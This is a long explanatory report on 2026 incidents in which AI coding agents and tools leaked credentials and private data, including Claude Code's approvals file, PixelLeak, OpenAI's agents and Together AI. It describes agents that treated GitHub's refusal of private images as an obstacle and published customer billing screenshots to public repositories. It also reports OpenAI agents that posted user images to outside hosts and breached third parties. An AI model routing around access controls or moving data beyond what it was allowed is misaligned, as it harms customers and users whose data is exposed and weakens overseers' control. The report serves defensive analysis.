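    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule is a pattern that allows any command starting with `npm test`. The second allows a single database query and contains the user name and address of the database. It also contains the password, which the command passes to the database program psql in the variable `PGPASSWORD`. If the database accepts connections from the internet, anyone who reads the file can log in.

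The agent usually writes the commands itself, and it may have found the password in an environment file or an earlier message, so the developer may never have typed it. Cybernews notes that a developer tired of approval prompts can easily overlook a password in a command.

An exact rule covers only one command. If the agent runs a different query on the same database, Claude Code prompts for approval again, and a second approval can save a second copy of the password. The list of saved approvals can grow long over months of work. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, Christian (2026) describes opening a Claude Code settings file in January to correct an MCP server entry and finding 37 credentials among the approved commands.

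Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's current models at the time, and concluded that it came from Claude Code rather than the model.

### Why the exclusion stayed on one computer

Claude Code has several settings files, which Anthropic's *Settings reference* divides into personal settings, project settings, local settings and those that an organisation deploys. Teams share the project file through Git, but Anthropic intended the local file, settings.local.json, to stay on the developer's computer.

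Git can read the list of files to exclude from several places. The project's .gitignore file is part of the repository, so everyone who copies the repository gets it. A global list in the user's own Git settings applies to every repository on that computer only.

Claude Code adds the approvals file to Git's global ignore list, never to the project's .gitignore. According to The Hacker News, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), it adds this exclusion the first time it writes the file in a Git repository.

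Apiiro found three situations that this does not cover:

- **A folder that becomes a repository later.** A developer may start a project without Git, approve some commands and turn on Git afterwards. When Claude Code wrote the file, there was no repository to trigger the exclusion.
- **A copy on another computer.** The second computer has its own Git settings, which may lack the exclusion.
- **A file that Git already tracks.** Git's exclusions apply only to files it has not yet started tracking. Once someone has committed the file, meaning saved it in the project's history, Git keeps recording changes to it.

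A line in .gitignore would have protected other computers too, but not a file that Git already tracked.

Developers can also publish the file without using Git. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that npm builds a package from the project folder. If the developer lists the files to include, npm leaves out Claude Code's folder by default. Otherwise, npm includes the folder without warning unless the developer adds it to a separate exclusion list.

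The file of saved approvals can also end up in Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Pplware's *Claude Code está a expor passwords e chaves secretas no GitHub* reports that Docker's copy instruction takes files from the working folder without checking Git's local exclusions.

### The first reports and the npm study

A user filed a bug report about the saved credentials on 11 August 2025. An automated program closed it as "not planned" on 3 January 2026, after 60 days without activity. The Hacker News reports that users filed three more, that none received a reply from Anthropic, and that three were closed automatically as inactive or duplicates.

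In January 2026, UpGuard collected 18,470 public copies of the file from GitHub to study which permissions developers gave Claude Code.

In April, Lakera, an AI security firm owned by Check Point, published the first systematic count of credentials. The developer Kirill Efimov had noticed the files in npm packages and posted about them on LinkedIn. To find out how common they were, Lakera built a program that followed npm's public feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and searched it for settings.local.json.

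The program checked about 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Credentials appeared in 33 files, in 30 packages. That is about one in 13 of the published settings files, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the packages checked.

Lakera found tokens for publishing npm packages and, in one case, an npm username, password and email address in a single saved command. Anyone who found a working publishing token could release a new version of the developer's software, as the attacker did with Cline. Other files held GitHub tokens, Telegram bot keys and production tokens for outside services.

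Some of the credentials Lakera lists mattered less, such as email addresses and passwords for test accounts on developers' own machines. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes the credentials as "live", but Lakera's post does not mention testing them.

### Apiiro's search of GitHub

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 different secrets.

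More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. These included 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service-role keys, which bypass row-level security, as the agent could in the 2025 Supabase demonstration. Apiiro also found 43 logins for public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud services.

Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also identified 63 organisations. One was a database company that had exposed a cloud key with administrator rights. Another had exposed the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

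Apiiro did not try to log in with any of the secrets it found. According to the French site Menow, Apiiro classified them by format and context, so some may have been expired or harmless. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been working.

In half of the repositories with secrets, the file had been there for at least 217 days, since about the end of March. That gave outsiders plenty of time to copy it, though Apiiro's study does not show that anyone used the credentials.

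Apiiro then widened its search to older versions of the file, the project settings that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts. This raised the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. GitLab notes that hundreds of the secrets remained only in a project's history because someone had since deleted the file.

### GitGuardian's longer count

GitGuardian published its own figures on 9 November. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that the firm checked all copies of this file uploaded to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026 and found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 repositories.

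GitGuardian also checked the credentials and found that 5,343 of them, about one in six, worked when it detected them. This is the strongest evidence in any of the studies that the leaks gave access to real systems. Owners may have replaced some of these credentials by November, so the number that still worked then could be lower.

The firm found another 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing Docker images. One token for the web services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of the same image. Each version had its own copy of the file, so deleting the file from the project would have left the token in all the published versions.

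#### Why the totals cannot be added

| | Lakera | Apiiro, main search | GitGuardian, GitHub count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it looked | New and updated npm packages | Public GitHub repositories | Uploads to GitHub |
| Period | A scan published in April 2026 | Files public on 1 to 3 November 2026 | January 2025 to 7 November 2026 |
| What it found | 33 files with credentials | 1,379 different secrets in 1,122 files | 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 repositories |
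| Did the credentials work? | No test reported | Not tested, but one owner confirmed a working key | 5,343 worked when detected |

Apiiro's main search covered what was public over three days, while GitGuardian counted uploads over more than 22 months. If a developer uploaded a key in February and deleted the file in March, GitGuardian would count the key, but Apiiro's main search would miss it. If the file was still there in November, both firms could count the key, and adding their totals would then count it twice.

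Apiiro's wider search included some deleted files, but GitGuardian's total is still 12 times as high. Part of the difference may come from repositories that owners deleted or made private before November. The firms may also have used different rules for what counts as a secret, since a password in a command can be hard to tell from a placeholder.

Lakera counted files rather than secrets, and a developer could have published the same file on both npm and GitHub. The share of files with credentials was about seven times as high on npm as in Apiiro's search. Developers who publish packages may have more credentials to leak, and the samples differ in date and in what the firms counted, so the comparison doesn't show that npm users are more careless.

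All three firms sell security products or services, so they benefit from attention to the problem. Their main findings are still credible because Anthropic did not dispute that the files were public or that they contained credentials.

### What the secret scanners missed

Many developers use secret scanners, programs that search code for credentials before or after upload. Apiiro ran two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files in which it had found secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed the same 215.

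At least one scanner flagged 907 files (1,122 minus 215). Their separate counts add up to 1,207, which is 300 more, so both scanners must have flagged the same 300 files.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both scanners flagged the file | 300 | 27% |
| Only gitleaks flagged it | 264 | 24% |
| Only TruffleHog flagged it | 343 | 31% |
| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19% |

Gitleaks alone would have missed half of the files, TruffleHog alone 43%, and the two together 19%. The figures count files rather than secrets, so a scanner could have flagged a file for one key and missed a password on the next line. They also depend on what Apiiro judged to be a secret.

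Scanners mostly look for the format of a credential, such as the fixed prefix that many services give their keys, or a long random string. But a database password can be an ordinary word. In the example file, only the variable name `PGPASSWORD` shows that the text after it is a password. Apiiro says both tools mostly let such commands through, even though database passwords were among the most common secrets in the files.

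Steve Giguere of Check Point told TechTalks that scanners are very good at finding known patterns in source code, but that these credentials were inside approved commands in an AI tool's settings. According to SecurityBrief US, he also said that existing precautions do not automatically cover new files created for AI tools.

Attackers can use the same scanners. In September 2025, Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected npm packages, ran TruffleHog on its victims' files. An attacker can therefore find working commands, and the passwords in them, in a settings file that the developer never shared.

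### Who put the passwords there

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to the findings on the forum Hacker News. He acknowledged that Claude Code had not removed secrets from the commands it saved, and said his team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. But he argued that developers should not put this file under version control. Because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when creating it, he concluded that "the files were manually created and checked in".

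To test this explanation, it helps to separate who created a file, who wrote the password into it and who added it to Git.

GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. People could imitate that form, but they are very unlikely to have done so every time, so the finding is strong evidence that Claude Code wrote the passwords into the files. It does not prove that Claude Code created each file, because a developer could have made one by hand or copied it from another project before Claude Code added rules to it.

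Apiiro traced the Git history of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets and found that in 539 of them (49%), a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file of saved approvals. Apiiro took this to mean that Claude itself often commits the file. The co-author line shows that Claude was involved in the commit and that the exclusion did not keep the file out of it. It does not prove that this commit added the password or that Claude chose to include the file, since a developer may have asked it to commit everything in the folder.

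In a personal account from ironPeak, a developer who works in security approved commands after a quick glance and accidentally committed settings.local.json. The developer noticed only later that the file was in the repository's history. It contained database passwords and API keys that had been saved automatically as part of the approved commands.

Cherny was right that Claude Code tries to keep the file private. The studies cannot show how often the exclusion worked, because they covered only files that had become public. But his explanation does not account for how the passwords got into the files. Because of the three gaps in the exclusion, a file created by Claude Code could also end up in Git without any manual work on it.

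#### Whether auto mode solves it

Cherny advised developers to use auto mode instead of maintaining lists of permissions. Auto mode asks the user for approval less often, so there are fewer chances to save a command. A reader pointed out that it can still ask about a sensitive command, and that the user's answer could save the password in the same way. Cherny replied "good catch".

He also recommended the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts offer. It would have caught many of the tokens with a known format, but Apiiro's test suggests that it would be much less reliable for passwords inside commands.

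### The fall after April 2026

New leaks fell 92% before the studies appeared in November, from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, by GitGuardian's count. The firm said it did not know what had changed and that Anthropic would have to answer that question.

Wider use of auto mode could have contributed by reducing the number of approvals users saved, but GitGuardian's figures do not measure this. Lakera's warning in April may have led some developers to exclude the file. A change in how Claude Code writes its rules could also have had an effect.

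Apiiro could still reproduce the underlying fault with newer models, so Anthropic had not removed it. The fall was also only in new leaks, so a password uploaded in April may still be public and working.

In November, Anthropic planned to prototype a change that would make auto mode catch commands containing secrets, and a basic secret scanner for Claude Code. Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo* reported that neither had a release date. The team acknowledged that these measures might not fully solve the problem.

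A built-in scanner that looked only for known key formats would miss the same passwords that gitleaks and TruffleHog miss. But unlike a scanner that checks only the finished file, Claude Code handles each command before saving it. If a command sets a password variable, Claude Code could replace the value, or run the command once without saving a rule.

### Saving approvals without saving passwords

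Apiiro recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands. This can keep a password out of the file, but it lets the agent run more commands without asking. In the example, the exact rule allows one harmless query, but a pattern covering every psql command would also let the agent delete a table. UpGuard had already found that developers gave Claude Code permission to download material from the web and to read, write and delete files without a prompt.

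Apiiro also recommends storing the password in an environment variable and referring to the variable by name in the command, which avoids this trade-off. The shell fills in the value when it runs the command, so the rule saved in the project folder contains only the name. An agent that prints all its environment variables would still expose the password, as in the NordLayer case.

A company can also block the file by name. GitLab describes a push rule, available on its paid plans, that rejects any upload adding settings.local.json to a repository. The rule checks only the file's name, so it blocks passwords that are ordinary words as well as keys with a known prefix. It does not check changes to a file that Git already tracks, and a rule set for a group of projects applies only to projects created afterwards. For older projects, an administrator has to remove existing copies of the file and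 set the rule on each project.

If a file with credentials has become public, the owner should replace the credentials before cleaning up. Apiiro found 211 public copies of affected repositories, which the original owners cannot edit. npm keeps published packages permanently, even versions marked as deprecated.

### Keys that people pasted in themselves

In other agent files, people add most of the credentials themselves. Radware's *The New .env* examined keys in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which coding agents read at the start of every session. In more than eight out of ten cases, a person had entered the key, typically a developer who pasted in a working key to get a tool running and then forgot to remove it.

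The GitHub tokens that researchers found in published MCP configurations in 2025 probably had a similar origin, since GitHub instructed users to put a token there. Counts of credentials in such files measure developers' habits more than agents' behaviour.

Radware notes that, unlike in older cases of keys left in code, a key in an agent's instruction file reaches the model in every session, even if the repository stays private. This happens because the agent's software puts the file into the model's context.

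Warning developers not to paste keys into files could prevent many of the leaks that Radware found. It would help less with settings.local.json, because Claude Code itself wrote the password to that file after the developer approved a command.

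## March to November 2026: agents that published private data during ordinary tasks

Claude Code's approvals file became public through a mixture of automated and human steps. In several other cases from 2026, an agent itself put private material where outsiders could get it while doing a task for its user. No attacker had planted instructions. The material included access keys, customers' billing records and pictures that people had uploaded to ChatGPT.

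### Whether agents' commits leak more secrets

GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public GitHub commits in 2025 that listed Claude Code as a co-author, compared with a baseline of 1.5%.

The agent may not have caused the gap. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* partly blames inexperienced developers who build software with AI. A beginner might have committed the same key by hand.

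The projects may also differ, because people who code with an agent may be more likely to build programs that use AI services, and each service needs a key. Leaks of such keys rose 81% in 2025. GitGuardian also found that setup guides for MCP servers often include instructions to put credentials in a configuration file, a practice that contributed to more than 24,000 exposed secrets. A developer who follows such a guide can leak the key whether the developer or the agent commits the file.

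Commit size could also affect GitGuardian's rate, which counts commits rather than lines of code. If agents put more code into each commit, each commit has more chances to include a secret. As with Apiiro's commit finding, the co-author line doesn't show who wrote the key.

GitGuardian's totals for the year also show that public commits grew by 43% and newly leaked secrets by 34%, so the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Claude Code's commits could still have leaked secrets more often than average if they were a small share of the total. To isolate the agent's effect, researchers would have to compare commits of similar size by the same developers, with and without an agent. Until someone does, the 3.2% figure is a good reason to check an agent's commits before publishing them, but weak evidence that using an agent makes leaks more likely.

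### Meta: a person acting on an agent's advice

In March 2026, a Meta employee followed an AI agent's advice, which exposed internal data to staff who were not authorised to see it. This was a failure to isolate data within the company, and no outsiders gained access.

It also differs from the other cases here because a person acted on the agent's suggestion. Limits on the agent's tools do not apply to an employee who follows its advice. Companies often rely on human approval to catch an agent's mistakes, but an employee who asks for advice because they don't know the answer is poorly placed to judge it.

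### PixelLeak: screenshots in public repositories

In September 2026, Glow Labs, part of the security firm Glow, described a leak by AI coding agents that it called PixelLeak. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations, including one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company. Glow did not name them.

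#### The missing upload feature

Developers who change how a screen looks often add screenshots to the pull request so that reviewers can check the result without running the program. A person can attach them on GitHub's website, but coding agents usually work from the command line. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that GitHub offered no way to attach images from the command line for private repositories.

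An agent could save the picture in the private repository and link to it. In a test by Glow, the agent rejected this option because reviewers would see a broken image. GitHub's image proxy, the intermediate server that CamoLeak exploited, fetches pictures without logging in, so it could not access the private file.

Because images in a public repository load normally, some agents left the code in the private repository but put the screenshots in a public one and linked to them from the pull request. The pull request looked complete, so reviewers had little reason to ask where the screenshots were stored.

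GitHub correctly refused an anonymous request for a private image. The agent treated the refusal as a technical obstacle to displaying the picture, much as the models in the Cursor login form test tried the terminal after the ignore list blocked a file.

At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

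#### Why employers did not see the images

In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. A company's administrators can control the repositories in its GitHub organisation, for example by forbidding public ones or scanning for secrets. Those controls don't cover employees' personal accounts, where employees can create public repositories without approval.

An agent that uses the employee's login can do the same. The manufacturer's agent ran on the employee's laptop and published outside the company's organisation, so the security team did not notice. Even if the team had known about the account, a scanner that searches text for credentials would have missed a customer's name in a picture.

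#### How the workaround spread

At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent had found the tool on its own. Gitshot stores its images under a fixed label, so outsiders can easily find them. Internal work leaked this way through over 100 public accounts. One account, belonging to someone at a financial services firm, showed a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client.

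Agents at a software vendor began routinely publishing screenshots. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Some of the uploads showed features that were weeks or months from release.

A skill lets an agent repeat a method without working it out again. This is useful when the method is sound, but here it also removed a chance for an agent, or a developer reading its reasoning, to notice that the repository was public. Reviewers of a saved skill therefore need to check where it sends data as well as whether it works.

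#### The laboratory test

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5, using a private repository that contained a version of Minesweeper. The agent had to show reviewers the screenshots while keeping everything except the game's single file out of the repository. It concluded that the screenshots had to go somewhere else and wrote, "so I created a new public repo".

Glow calls this reasoning representative of agents at many affected organisations. The test shows that a capable model could choose to publish the images without an attacker's influence, but not how often it would. The images were harmless pictures of Minesweeper, so the test does not show whether the same model would have published a customer's bill. The manufacturer's case is better evidence on that point, because its agent did publish billing records.

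PixelLeak is an exposure. The images were public, and some contained customers' data, but Glow's findings do not establish that anyone else downloaded them.

#### What would have prevented it

Glow recommends that a company's security team, rather than individual developers, control how agents are configured and stop agents from working unattended. It also advises companies to look for work stored in personal accounts, including those of former employees, and to read a skill's instructions before using it.

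A permission prompt that clearly said the new repository would be public could have stopped the leak. But the developer had asked for screenshots and might have approved whatever seemed necessary to get them. An upload feature that applied the private repository's permissions would have made the workaround unnecessary. A company could do something similar with an internal image store that its agents can use and its reviewers can open.

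### OpenAI: users' images on outside websites

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the data did not come from users. However, OpenAI had found "53 instances to date" in which agents posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites. Many headlines gave the figure as 53 images, although one instance could involve several images.

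OpenAI reported the image leak in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that also covers a different kind of failure, its agents' intrusions into outside systems. The agents moved the images while carrying out tasks, and Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* notes that no outside hacker stole them.

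#### What users had agreed to

Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. Data from business customers is not used for training unless an administrator opts in.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem* points out that allowing a company to train on an image is very different from having an agent send it to another company. Users had a setting that determined whether an image could enter the training data, but it did not control what an agent could do with the image afterwards. OpenAI said of the transfers, "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

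OpenAI removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers before training, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026). But three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that personal details could remain. Removing a photograph's metadata doesn't remove a visible face or street sign.

Anonymisation, which was meant to protect users, also left them unable to find out whether their own pictures had been posted. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not notify the people affected because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to their owners.

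OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people, when the agents had posted them or how it knew they came from users. It said the transfers predated the new safeguards it introduced after the Hugging Face incident. It has since added monitoring and tested its systems for ways data could leak. Its staff are reviewing older activity month by month, so the count could rise.

Business users face a related risk when they give an agent access to their own data. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce told Mills that an agent with access to sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while following an employee's instruction. The agents in PixelLeak had revealed sensitive information in this way.

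#### How private an unlisted link is

The agents posted the images as unlisted links. The hosting sites did not display them publicly, but anyone with the address could open them. By 25 September, the hosts had removed most of the images at OpenAI's request, but some were still online.

A separate case shows how outsiders can find such links. SpaceXSI's Grok Build, an agent that builds apps from users' descriptions, published the apps at unlisted addresses. According to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, each address contained four random words with up to 38 bits of randomness. That allows up to about 275 billion combinations (2³⁸), so a particular address would be very hard to guess.

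Grok Build put the random words in front of the domain name, so they appeared in DNS lookups. Rehberger's 2025 demonstration had also used DNS lookups to get a secret out of Claude Code. Some DNS services record these lookups, and the Grok Build addresses ended up in databases that anyone could search, so nobody had to guess them. Google's Gemini puts the random part after the domain name, where a DNS lookup does not include it.

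The security firm Claroc found exposed apps from a hospital group, a fire department and SpaceXSI. The SpaceXSI material included a sales map of 594 important accounts. Claroc estimated that about 2% of the apps held material of high or critical severity. Only one of the exposed apps asked for a password. SpaceXSI took down 24 of its own apps but, according to Claroc, not those that other users had left open.

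Image-hosting sites may construct their links differently, so the OpenAI images were not necessarily discoverable in the same way. But in both cases, anyone who had the address could get access, and software routinely stores and shares addresses because it isn't designed to keep them secret.

### Together AI: a key committed to a public repository

Together AI runs AI models for other companies, which send it prompts and receive the answers. On 21 November 2026, it published *Security event* (2026), a notice to customers about an incident involving some of their prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, gives the sequence:

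1. Together AI collected samples of customers' prompts to test its software and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face. The samples came from requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July.
2. During work on a public GitHub repository named xorl, an AI coding agent committed a credential that gave access to the private repository.
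3. An automated scanner detected the credential, and the company reversed the commit.
4. While the credential was exposed, an unauthorised party had obtained it and used it to download the samples.
5. That party searched the prompts for credentials to other services and tested whether they worked.

The case is a confirmed loss because someone took the data and tried to use it. The scanner detected the data after publication, but too late to stop someone from copying it.

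Reversing a commit also normally leaves the key in the project's history, so the owner still has to cancel it.

#### The decoys in the prompts

Five of the credentials the intruder tested were decoys belonging to the security firm Dragos. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes the experiment. From July to November, Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake credentials and unique web addresses, then watched for anyone using them. Each decoy appeared in only one prompt, so its use proved that somebody had read that prompt.

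Dragos found signs that attackers had compromised at least three providers. In the largest case, they took a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud services, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The providers processed the fake keys alongside real customers' prompts, so the attackers had almost certainly copied those prompts too.

Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many providers, removed three of them after the experiment. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three, and no published source links Together AI's incident to their removal.

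The decoys show that the Together AI intruder was searching the prompts for working keys, as the Cursor attacker had searched old sessions. A customer's agent could have put a key in a prompt through its tool output without the user knowing.

#### What Together AI did not disclose

Isshiki notes that Together AI did not say how long the credential had been exposed or how many customers were affected. At the time of the notice, the company was still checking whether the prompts contained real credentials or sensitive personal data.

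Faisal's account also doesn't name the agent or explain how it got the credential. The agent may have written the key into the code or committed a file in which a developer had left it. A company would address the first problem by limiting what the agent can read, and the second by cleaning up the project folder.

The company said it had no reason to believe the intruder had shared the prompts, and that it understood the samples had been deleted. Customers cannot easily verify this, so they would be safer replacing any password they had sent in an affected prompt.

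#### What changed afterwards

Together AI said it was moving to credentials that expire quickly or work only for particular tasks, and to access without stored keys where possible. These credentials could have limited the theft if they had expired soon enough or had not given access to the customer prompts. The company also changed its rules for using coding agents and started checking every pull request for credentials.

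That check can prevent exposure only if it runs on the developer's computer or rejects the upload before GitHub publishes it. Opening a pull request in a public repository makes its contents public immediately, as in the GitHub MCP attack of 2025.

Together AI also stopped storing prompts by default for new accounts, a setting called zero data retention. Existing customers with sensitive data have to turn it on themselves. If the setting works as described, someone with a leaked credential would find no stored prompts to read. However, Dragos found that attackers had read prompts at some AI providers even when customers had requested zero retention.

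### Why the access controls allowed it

In the PixelLeak cases, the developer was allowed to view the billing screen and to create a public repository. The agent used the developer's access for both, so the access checks correctly allowed it. The billing system had no information about where the screenshot would go, GitHub had none about where it came from, and no rule barred pictures of that screen from public repositories.

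The same gap exists for human employees, but companies expect them to know that a customer's bill is confidential, and can train them and discipline those who ignore the rules. An agent can receive an employee's access without knowing this, and a request to show reviewers a screenshot doesn't include a warning about confidentiality.

The lethal trifecta is of little use for predicting such leaks. An agent that can read private data and publish files, but never sees a stranger's text, has only two of the three parts, so under Meta's rule it could work without human approval. The rule is meant to prevent prompt injection, but an agent can also leak data without injected instructions if it misjudges where to put a screenshot.

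Rules that join reading to publishing could have stopped these leaks, though each has a cost:

| Case | What the agent could read | Where it could publish | Rule that would join the two | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelLeak | Internal screens | Public repositories in the developer's account | After opening private work, the agent needs approval to publish anything | More interruptions for developers who also work on public projects |
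| Together AI | A credential for the private repository | A public code repository | Software checks each commit for credentials before it leaves the computer | False alarms, and passwords that the scanner does not recognise |
| OpenAI | Images from users | Image-hosting sites | Agents working with user data can connect only to approved addresses | Researchers cannot let these agents practise with ordinary websites |

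Simply banning agents from posting would be too broad. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents also reposted information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that was already public. This may have been a nuisance to the sites involved, but it revealed no secrets. The software needs a record of where material came from to treat such information differently from a user's photograph.

Taint tracking is meant to supply that knowledge, but screenshots make tracking harder because a screenshot of a file is a new image without the file's "Confidential" label. The approval rule for PixelLeak avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent has opened during the session, regardless of what the screenshot shows. Like an ignore rule, it would work only if the software also applied it to terminal commands.
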